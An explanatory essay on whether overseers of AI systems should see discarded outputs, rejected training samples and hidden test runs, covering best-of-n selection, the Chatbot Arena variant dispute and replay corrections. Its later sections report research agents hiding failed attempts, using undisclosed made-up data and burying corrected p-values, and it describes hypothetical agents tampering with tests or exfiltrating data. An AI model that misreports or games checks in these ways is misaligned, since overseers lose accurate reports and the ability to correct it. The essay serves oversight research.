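# Should overseers of AI systems see discarded candidates, rejected samples and negative results?

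## What is discarded when AI systems are trained, tested and used?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that runs on a language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same request, because the model picks its words partly at random. Developers and users therefore ask for many answers and keep the best one, or run a test several times and publish a single figure. Developers also train more versions of a model than they release. Discarded material consists of the outputs, model versions, attempts and test results that a person or system produced but did not use or report.

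An overseer is anyone responsible for checking an AI system, from a programmer who supervises a coding tool to a government regulator. Overseers mostly see what is kept. Whether they should also see the discarded material depends partly on what it is, which varies a good deal between training, testing and everyday use.

### Eight patches for one bug

Suppose a payroll program rounds overtime pay wrongly, and a programmer asks an AI agent to fix it. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, with little human help. The software around the agent starts eight runs at once, each in its own copy of the code. In each run, the agent reads the code, finds what looks like the fault and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the program's files. One of the eight patches corrects the rounding, another only changes the number on the payslip,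 and another fixes the rounding but breaks the tax calculation.

A scorer, often a second language model and sometimes combined with automatic tests, then gives each patch a score. The programmer reads the patch with the highest score, along with a short explanation, and may never learn that there were seven others. This procedure is called best-of-n, where a system produces n candidate outputs (here, eight), scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

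Real systems work in much the same way. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) ran an agent 16 times on each of 500 software problems, scored each patch between 0 and 1, and selected the highest-scoring patch for each problem. A user would not have seen the output of the other 15 runs.

Developers accept this waste because the results improve. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that an agent solved 55.0% of the problems in a standard coding test when it had one attempt, and 68.2% when a scorer chose among eight. Two other scorers, also choosing among eight attempts from the same agent, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%, so they must have discarded some working patches that the better scorer found and given higher scores to faulty ones.

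Anthropic described a mixed procedure when it announced its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the tests visible in the code, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The model scored 82.0% on the same coding test with this procedure, compared with an average of 77.2% over ten trials without it. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it ran in parallel.

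What happens to the losing patches depends on the tool. *Best-of-N delegation*, the documentation for the coding tool Bernstein, describes a score that combines passing tests, code style, the size of the change and running time, together with a ranking by a cheap language model. Bernstein merges the winner into the program and deletes the other working copies, so the user doesn't see them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an option also called best-of-N, but it shows users the alternatives. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's announcement that users can get several responses to one task and pick the best approach themselves.

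### Rejected answers in training data

Developers discard far more before anyone uses the model. Rejection sampling means producing candidates and keeping only those that pass a test, either for use or as training data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its part of model training. The developer picks prompts, has the current model write many answers to each, and scores the answers with a reward model, which has learned to predict how good an answer is. The developer then trains the original model further on only the top answers. Best-of-n generates and scores answers the same way but doesn't train the model on them. According to Lambert, successful versions of rejection sampling have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. A developer who keeps one answer out of 10 discards 90% of them,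 and one who keeps one out of 30 discards about 97%.

The rule for selecting training data can discard whole prompts as well as poor answers. In a small example in Lambert's book, a developer has four answers to each of five prompts and wants to keep five of the twenty. The developer could keep the best answer to each prompt or the five highest-scoring answers overall. The second rule keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. An overseer who read the resulting training data would find no trace of the fifth prompt.

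*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on models that rank lists of items, sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts. An automatic checker went through each set of eight in order and kept at most the first response that passed. It kept 1,940 of the 48,000 responses. About two thirds of the prompts produced nothing usable, and some of the discarded responses may have been good ones that came after the first success.

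Developers usually discard material to improve quality, and throwing away bad training examples is, in most cases, part of doing the job properly. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compared two copies of a model, one trained on examples that had passed a filter and the other on unfiltered examples. The first averaged 0.421 across a group of benchmarks and the second 0.205.

Discarded samples include more than bad answers. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) breaks down 4,244 discarded training runs by the reason for dropping them. A model acting as judge had rejected 41.35% as wrong or poor. Another 28.30% failed because the simulated environment broke down, and 8.25% because of temporary technical faults in the model supplying the examples. In 22.05% of cases, more than 900 runs, the agent had used software outside the set the task was expected to need. A safety team would probably ignore the technical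 faults but might well want to look at the runs with unexpected software use, although many of them may be harmless.

Some rejected answers stay in the training data. In one common family of methods, the developer gives the model pairs of answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains it to widen the gap in probability between them. Lambert notes that the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected one falling further. The rejected answer helps shape the model, but no user will see it, and an outside overseer will see it only if the developer shares the data.

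### Unreleased versions, repeated tests and abandoned attempts

Developers can discard whole models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The public knows about this version because of press reports and OpenAI's statement. If a developer dropped a version without disclosing it and trained another, outsiders would not know to ask about it.

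Test results accumulate in a similar way. Because a model's answers vary, developers and evaluators repeat their tests and then decide what to report. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a coding benchmark, distinguishes three measures for a model that tries each task three times: the share of tasks solved on all three trials, on a single trial, and on at least one of the three. A task that the model solves once and fails twice counts as a failure on the first measure and a success on the last. In a safety test, a model might give away a password on one trial out of three. That trial is a negative result, meaning a test result that counts against the claim its producer wants to make, and a report on either of the other two trials alone would omit it.

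Runs also drop out for mundane reasons. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how coding agents fail, needed 5,040 runs to cover 240 tasks with each of 21 combinations of model and supporting software. Of these, 1,197 crashed or never finished. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers then removed tasks without a full set of runs, which left 1,794 runs, including 1,184 failures. The final set excluded nearly two thirds of the planned runs, even though the researchers were studying failure and had good reason to keep failed runs.

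Finally, some material is discarded within a single run. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes an agent that can run tests repeatedly until it gets a passing result. Anthropic let an earlier coding agent continue until the model decided it had finished or ran out of room in its context window. Along the way, an agent may try a fix, see a test fail, undo the change and try something else, but the finished patch contains only the last attempt.

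Discarded attempts can be found in the run log, the step-by-step record of what an agent or experiment did, including what failed. Run logs matter most where the agent also chooses what to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out scientific projects, required the systems to log every experimental trial. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which deals with how such systems choose their experiments, explains that a complete log is needed because a record of only the winning experiment cannot show whether the evidence supported the choice or the system got lucky.

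### Who would disclose, and to whom

The developer holds, and could disclose, the rejected training data, unreleased model versions and test results. The agent, or at least the software around it, holds the abandoned attempts from its current task. A developer is a company with a commercial interest in looking good and staff who can answer questions. An agent's account of its own work is another output of the model, and its user may have no other source.

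There are four kinds of overseer:

- a user who supervises an agent;
- a developer's own safety team;
- an outside evaluator, who tests the developer's models;
- a regulator.

Overseers have different needs. The programmer with the payroll bug could read seven more patches in an afternoon but could do nothing with 46,000 rejected training responses. A regulator has no use for the patches but might care very much about one failed safety test. The safety team oversees the developer's models but also belongs to the company that would have to disclose to everyone outside.

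### Four duties that are easy to confuse

"Disclosure" can refer to several different obligations, and a discloser can meet one of them while neglecting the others.

Keeping discarded material makes later inspection possible, but does not by itself give anyone else access. Bernstein's tool deletes the losing working copies, so nobody can inspect them later. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and online search, kept full records of the runs collected to train the model on computer tasks. It retained 11,653 of 11,944 raw runs from one source, including 3,165 labelled as unsuccessful.

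**A discloser can state how many attempts there were.** This takes almost no effort, and the discloser can do it even after deleting the attempts, provided that someone counted them. *Simulate to Generalize* gives both a count and the reasons for rejection. Anthropic's account of the 82.0% result describes the method but doesn't give the count.

Overseers who get access only on request have to know that there is something to ask for. A programmer who believes the agent wrote one patch will not request the other seven. A right of access therefore does little for most users unless they are also told how many candidates there were.

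**Presenting the material unasked** requires the discloser to act first. When OpenAI slowed the release of an Astra model in August 2026 over its abilities in cyberattack and defence, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That was notice of a decision, which is much less than handing over the test results behind it. A discloser who volunteers information also decides how much to share, unless a rule specifies the amount.

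### Discovery

Courts have long dealt with people who would rather not show the evidence they hold. Discovery is the stage of a legal case in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. It assumes two opposed parties, each with a reason to hide what hurts it, and a judge who settles disputes about what they must hand over. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rules for civil cases in US federal courts, which include a counterpart to each of the four duties. Rule 37(e) lets a judge act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for the case. Rule 26(b)(5) requires a party that withholds a document as privileged to describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, which is a fuller version of stating a number. Rule 34 covers access on request.

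Rule 26(a) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to disclose some information "without awaiting a discovery request", but the documents and witnesses it covers are those the party may use to support its own case. A damaging memo generally comes out only if the opponent asks for it, and Rule 34 requires the request to describe the items sought with "reasonable particularity". Opposing lawyers can do this because they know roughly what a company's files contain, whereas a programmer who is shown a single patch does not know that a file of rejected ones exists.

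### Four possible answers

How much of the discarded material should an overseer see? There are four possible answers.

1. **Show everything:** the overseer receives all the discarded material together with the result.
2. **Show what is material:** the overseer receives only those discarded items that matter enough to affect the judgement at hand, by some test like the ones that courts use.
3. **Show only the final result:** the overseer judges the output, model or score on its merits, and the rest stays with whoever produced it.
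4. **Show the number of attempts and a random sample:** the overseer learns how many attempts there were and examines a few that the discloser had no hand in choosing.

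## How does seeing only the chosen result mislead an overseer?

An overseer who sees only the chosen result may overestimate the system, because luck can help a result get chosen. The overseer may also miss misbehaviour that appeared only in the discarded runs. These problems need separate treatment, because a result can be as good as it looks and still come from a system that misbehaved in other runs.

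### One pass, but out of how many runs?

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will give away a password. An unsafe model usually does, but on 5% of runs it happens to keep the secret and passes. Call the chance of passing a single run p, so that the chance of failing it is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of failing all n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case there is at least one pass, and the chance of that is

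1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs and a 75% chance in 27. A developer who runs the test 27 times and reports only a pass can therefore make most unsafe models look safe without faking any results.

The strength of a reported pass as evidence of safety is the chance that a safe model would produce it divided by the chance that an unsafe one would. If a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes 5% of the time, a pass from a single run favours "safe" by 19 to 1. If the test is run 27 times and the overseer sees only a pass, a safe model is practically certain to supply one and an unsafe model has a 75% chance of doing so, which reduces the ratio to about 1.3 to 1.

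| Runs | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once | How far one reported pass favours "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 27 | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |

An overseer who started out undecided should be 95% confident after a pass on the only run but only 57% confident after a pass picked from 27 runs, even though the two test reports could be identical.

Seeing the 26 missing results would settle the matter. If they were all failures, each would favour "unsafe" by 19 to 1, and together they would far outweigh the single pass. Learning only that there were 27 runs is less useful, because the overseer would know to stop trusting the pass but not what to believe instead. If the overseer picks one of the 27 runs at random and looks at the result, that result again favours either "safe" or "unsafe" by 19 to 1.

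The arithmetic is the same whether a developer selects the result, an agent reports only its successful attempt, or a litigant consults several experts and calls only the favourable one to testify.

### Runs that resemble each other

Real runs are often not independent. If the developer switches off the model's randomness, all 27 runs give the same result. The 5% then means that one in twenty unsafe models always passes and the rest always fail. Repeating the test doesn't help the developer get a pass, so a reported pass keeps its full value as evidence, 19 to 1.

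Most cases fall in between. Suppose that half of all unsafe models pass 10% of the time and the other half never pass. The average pass rate is still 5%, but 27 runs now produce a pass for only 47% of unsafe models, and the reported pass favours "safe" by 2.1 to 1. Correlation can also help the developer. A tester who rewords the prompt after each failure avoids repeating what failed, and may get a pass sooner than with independent runs.

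So if an overseer knows only the number of runs, the strength of the pass as evidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to 19 to 1. To narrow that range, the overseer needs to know something about how the discarded results varied.

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail. If a developer uses such a test to measure several equally good models, each with some random error, and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average excess is at most the standard deviation of the error times √(2 ln n), where n is the number of models and ln is the natural logarithm. The excess grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as each measurement gets more precise.

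### Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Excluding ties, voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models and 42 providers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under code names, saw the scores privately and published only the version they preferred, which is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates.

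The leaderboard's public data left out the private tests. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Twenty-seven identified themselves as Meta's in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten as Google's. A separate leaderboard for tasks with images added another 16 for Meta, bringing its total to 43. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

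A model's account of its own origin is weak evidence. One variant identified Meta as its maker in 73 responses, but for a few others the attribution rests on a single response. Several of the leaderboard operators' own models identified themselves as OpenAI's or Google's, and the researchers had to reassign them. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, noted that Cohere Labs, where much of the team worked, corrected the figures for Google's testing after publication. The three months also came shortly before Meta's launch, so another company might have come out on top in a different quarter. Even if a fair number of the 27 attributions were wrong, though, Meta would still have had many hidden variants.

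### How much did the selection gain?

Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operators knows what the unpublished variants scored, so Singh and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew scores at random from a bell curve centred on 1,200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. The main text says that ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. An appendix on the same simulation gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the larger figure.

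They also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The company that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, replied that the 100 points came from the spread the researchers had picked for their bell curve and had nothing to do with the actual leaderboard. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which faded towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer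 the complaint, because a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher of the two scores.

The more important disagreement is about what counts as inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note on the simulation, distinguishes choosing a variant that scored well by luck from choosing one that voters prefer. The operators regard only the luck as a bias, and a temporary one, and write that "[h]elping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

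The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. The appendix by Singh and colleagues gives about 18 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. That figure uses the upper limit given above. The exact average for a bell curve is nearer 14, and the operators' figure is 11. Gains are larger when the variants truly differ. In one of the appendix's examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the best of 50 gains about 56. Under the same assumptions, only about 5 of those points are luck, and the other 51 come from choosing a variant that voters like better.

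The operators are right that the simulated 100 points mostly measure something other than luck, but the selection may still have done harm. A developer who enters one model competes against the best of another developer's 27 variants. In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one this way. Arena answered that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option.

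Voters' preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different shares of data from the leaderboard. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on leaderboard-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge rather than live human voting. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect, but the knowledge scores still suggest that a model can improve at this kind of contest without improving in general.

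Meta's own leaderboard entry is a more direct example. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operators' statement that Meta's listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Until then, anyone who checked the ranking before downloading Llama 4 saw a different model's score.

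### Who was arguing, and what changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has thirteen authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere or its research arm. Cohere develops language models and competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI on this leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted models, and that they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They also submitted private variants for their experiments. Arena counted nine unreleased models that it had helped Cohere test since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

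Arena's operators have a financial interest of their own. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, and that its customers include the laboratories whose models Arena ranks. The service began after the dispute, so it can't explain the operators' original reply, but it now gives them a reason not to annoy large developers. This interest doesn't affect the proof that the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, but it is a reason to be careful with the parts of the dispute that depended on judgement, such as how much spread to put into a simulation.

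Singh and colleagues asked the operators to stop developers from withdrawing scores, to cap private testing (for example, at three variants at a time) and to publish every variant's result. Arena denied having an "unstated policy" and cited rules that had been public since March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, limited the public list to models that outsiders could use. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had left this unclear. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement and commits the operators to keeping a public list of retired models and sharing all the votes behind the leaderboard.

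Arena also introduced a "preliminary" tag on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A model tested anonymously before its release now carries the tag until it has collected enough new votes. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, because the new votes were not used to choose the model.

The tag does not address the number of hidden variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still lets developers test multiple variants, with no stated cap beyond the system's capacity. Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model during testing. But once a test of a model already on the market begins, nobody can stop it, and the score is published. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps both rules. Neither version requires Arena or the developer to publish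 how many variants came before the listed one. The April 2026 version also promises to share only portions of the data, whereas the mid-2025 policy promised all the votes behind the ranking.

### Misbehaviour among the discards

Selection can hide harmful candidates as well as mediocre scores. Suppose a company gives 10,000 tasks to the agent that wrote eight patches for the payroll bug, and the agent writes eight candidates for each task. Suppose also that one candidate in 1,000 is harmful. For example, it might fix the bug but also copy the staff's bank details to an outside server. About 80 of the 80,000 candidates will then be harmful.

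Now suppose that the scorer always picks a harmless candidate if there is one. A programmer then sees a harmful patch only if all eight candidates for a task are harmful. If the candidates are independent, the chance of that is 0.001 to the eighth power, or one in a trillion trillion. The company's programmers see 10,000 harmless patches, and all 80 harmful ones are among the 70,000 discards.

The programmers would be right to conclude that the agent and scorer together deliver harmless patches, but they would underestimate how often the agent writes harmful ones. After seeing no harmful cases in 10,000, a statistician would normally say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The agent's actual rate is 10 in 10,000.

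Even if the scorer catches every harmful patch, a safety team has to consider what happens when the setup changes, though a user who will always run the agent with this scorer might reasonably not care. If the company saves money by running the agent once per task, about ten harmful patches will get through in the next 10,000 tasks. The same number will get through if the company keeps all eight runs but switches to a scorer that can't recognise this kind of harm, because that scorer will pick harmful candidates as often as any others.

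Some scorers would do worse than that. An agent might tamper with the tests so that its patch appears to pass, and a scorer that relies on those tests would then prefer the harmful candidate. With p at 0.1% and eight candidates, the formula for the password test gives a 0.8% chance that at least one is harmful. Over 10,000 tasks, a scorer that always chose a harmful candidate when there was one would deliver about 80 of them. The same agent therefore produces zero, ten or about 80 visible cases of harm, depending on the scorer, which the programmers may know nothing about.

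Selection hides less misbehaviour when the harmful candidates are correlated. The 80 harmful candidates might all come from ten tasks on which the agent misbehaved in every run. The scorer would then have no harmless candidate to choose for those tasks, and ten harmful patches would reach the programmers even though the scorer made no mistakes. Selection is best at hiding misbehaviour that is rare and scattered across tasks, which an overseer is also least likely to find by testing the agent a few times.

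An agent can also cause damage before the scorer has any results to choose from. If it deletes a shared file or sends an email during a run, discarding its patch doesn't restore the file or recall the email. The rejected attempt's log may be the only explanation of what went wrong.

### When the discards don't matter

Hidden selection doesn't mislead an overseer who can check the chosen result completely. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in a formal language, where a computer program checks every step. The system may have discarded 10,000 failed proofs before finding this one, but a wrong proof can't pass a sound checker, so p is zero and 1 − (1 − p)^n is zero for any n. The same is true of the factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them together.

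The check has to be very good, though, and it has to cover the right thing. If a fault in the checker let through one wrong proof in a million, a single attempt would carry little risk, but 10,000 wrong attempts would have about a 1% chance of producing a false success. Someone also has to read the statement at the top of the proof, because a checker can't verify that it is the one the mathematician intended. Ordinary software tests are far weaker than proof checkers. The payroll patch that changed only the number on the payslip would pass any test that checked only payslips, and the more patches the agent tries, the more likely it is that one passes this way.

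Where no complete check exists, a fresh test can remove much of the inflation. If an overseer decides beforehand to accept the outcome and then runs the password test once more, the result is worth 19 to 1 however many runs the developer hid. Arena's new votes after a model's release work the same way.

Checking the chosen result completely, or testing it afresh, will not reveal misbehaviour in the other runs. For example, a valid proof is still valid if the agent tried to alter the proof checker in a discarded run. That attempt doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants the theorem, but a company needs to know about it before giving the same agent access to its servers.

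## Do AI agents report their failed attempts?

An agent that does a research or programming task usually also writes the report on it, so it decides which attempts the reader hears about. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents often leave out attempts that would change the reader's mind, or mention them deep in a report that opens with the success. How often this happens varies widely with the model, the task and the wording of the request. The run log usually contains much of what the report omits.

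### Choosing an experiment by its test score

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once to measure how well the final version performs on new data. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is too high on average, for the same reason that the best of 27 leaderboard scores is.

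*The More You Automate, the Less You See* examined how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to develop or report. Both take a project from the first idea to a finished paper, and both use a language model to judge the candidate experiments. The researchers collected 20 projects and took five candidates from each project's log, so that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so the candidate that did best in training and validation now did worst on the test. A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate from both versions.

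The AI Scientist v2 did not report its failed attempts. In 200 trials with the original scores, it chose the top candidate 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. In 200 trials with the scores reversed, it chose the top candidate 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It chose the bottom candidate in 1% of trials before the reversal and 10% after, and the top candidate in 78.5% before and 43.5% after.

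The reversed sets are artificial, because a model that does badly in training rarely does best on the test. A careful researcher who saw that pattern would suspect a bug. But the experiment shows that both systems let their judge see the test scores and that the scores influenced the judge.

The same systems also left out facts about their data. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled some examples, which capped achievable accuracy at 80% in half the runs and 70% in the rest. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those three and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and it sometimes didn't mention this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper.

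### What an auditor can find in the logs

The researchers then tested whether an auditor could catch post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing the test results. They assembled 200 projects, half with this fault, and had a language model audit them. When the auditor saw only the finished paper, it flagged 32% of the faulty projects and 25% of the sound ones. A flag was therefore nearly worthless, because a flagged project was only 1.3 times as likely to be faulty as sound. When the auditor also had the run logs and the code, it flagged 67% of the faulty projects and 27% of the sound ones, which raised that ratio to about 2.5.

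That is a real improvement, but it still missed a third of the faulty projects. More than a quarter of the sound projects were flagged too, so an overseer would have had to check every flag by hand.

These systems are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the auditor was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A current model would probably find more in the same logs. But it could not do much better with the paper alone if the paper contains no trace of the other four candidates.

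### Significant findings in data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested four recent agents on data from 100 simulated trials of an employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, at six and twelve months. The simulated programme had no effect on any of these outcomes.

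The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, then looked at the p-value the agent reported. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant. Someone who chooses the analysis before looking at data like these will get a significant result about 5% of the time.

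Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, an agent that ran all 18 and reported the best would find something significant about 60% of the time, by the formula for the password test. Reaching Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna must have had other ways to search, such as restricting the sample or changing the control variables. Nearly all of the inflation came from the choice of what to report, since the analyses themselves were sound. When the researchers ran programs that Luna had written for this kind of data on new datasets with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant.

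The agents followed the instruction to deliver a compelling finding, so these rates are weak evidence about how an agent would report on a narrow question with a fixed method. But the prompt also required them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, and many real requests resemble it. The result doesn't depend on simulated data either. Gunsilius and colleagues took three published economics studies and replaced the real treatments with shuffled or invented ones. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

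### Replaying the agent to estimate what it would have discarded

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy for this kind of selection that doesn't require a record of the discarded analyses. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so an overseer can run it many times on slightly different data and see how often it chooses the same analysis.

One of their examples uses data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage.

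1. Luna analysed the data on all 410 restaurants and reported that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. The researchers kept the code for this analysis.
2. They drew random subsamples of 150 restaurants and ran Luna's code on each, without involving the agent. They put a subsample in the "favourable" group if its p-value was 0.025 or less, and in the other group if it was higher.
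3. They gave a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one of the subsamples, and let it do the whole job from the beginning. Once it had settled on an analysis, they recorded whether this was the same as the original.
4. They repeated this 3,000 times. Luna chose the original analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others.
5. They worked out how often it would choose that analysis overall. If the wage rise had no effect, only 2.5% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate is 2.5% of 12.6% plus 97.5% of 7.2%, or about 7.3%.
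6. They divided 12.6% by 7.3% to get the selection multiplier, 1.72, and multiplied the reported p-value by it. The corrected p-value is 0.043.

In symbols, let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the original analysis, and a₀ the share of the others. Then

corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the results, a₁ equals a₀, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value does not change. The more the choice depended on a good result, the larger the multiplier. In the minimum-wage example, the corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence limit, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052.

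The correction was far larger in the simulated employment trials, with a median multiplier of 19. Luna returned to its original analysis on about 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. With 640 replays for each analysis, the correction reduced the share of false findings that were significant from 98% to 5.1%, close to the 5% that a pre-planned test would give.

Replay estimates what an agent would have reported if its data had come out differently. Even a complete run log doesn't show this, because it records only what the agent did with the data it had. But replay doesn't recover the original attempts, so an overseer still needs the log to check whether the agent deleted a file or used a forbidden source during the run.

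### What replay assumes and costs

The method works only if the user fixed the prompt before seeing any results. If a researcher got a disappointing answer, reworded the request and tried again, replaying the final prompt would miss that round of selection. The data must also consist of independent units, such as restaurants or people, and the agent's test must be one that would be valid if someone had chosen it in advance.

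The agent must also favour good results at least as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data. Otherwise the correction will be too small, however many replays are run. The agent also has to choose its original analysis again often enough to allow an estimate. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, Luna never did so on any subsample, so no estimate was possible. A vague request such as "find me something interesting" makes this more likely.

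Gunsilius and colleagues call another assumption "trust your agent". The agent's code must do what the agent says it does, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether two analyses match. This remedy for selective reporting still depends on truthful reporting, but much less than a full list of failures would. The agent has to describe the analysis it kept but not those it dropped, and an overseer can check the description against the code. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, verify Luna's matches.

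Replay also needs the same model with the same tools, which may not be available for long. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* had to replace The AI Scientist v2's default model for writing code because it was no longer offered. An overseer who opens an inquiry two years after a project ends may be unable to replay the work.

The correction is slow because each replay repeats the agent's choice of analysis, which took up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code. The minimum-wage example needed 3,000 replays for a single p-value. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers gave the simulated programme a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test planned in advance detected it 79% of the time and the corrected test 49.5%. With a true effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%.

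### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

Agents sometimes disclose their searches. On the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. Luna did so for 58% of its findings. So readers of many of these reports could have learned roughly how many attempts the agents had made.

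The agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline finding. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the written reports gave the corrected value in the opening, and 31% to 85% of the reports on significant findings opened without any concrete reason for doubt. A busy reader would have come away with the wrong impression, even though the corrected value appeared further down.

The corrections are also statistically unreliable. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It works if the researcher lists the tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis that might be reported. The agents instead counted the tests they happened to run. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and applied a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count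 ranged from 6 to 194. Across all the replays it reported 129 distinct analyses, most of which were not among the original 26. Gunsilius and colleagues describe its list as "both too short to be valid and long enough to erase the finding". Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

As with the correlated password tests, overseers need to know how similar the attempts were as well as how many there were, because 26 near-copies of one regression offer far fewer chances of a lucky result than 26 unrelated regressions.

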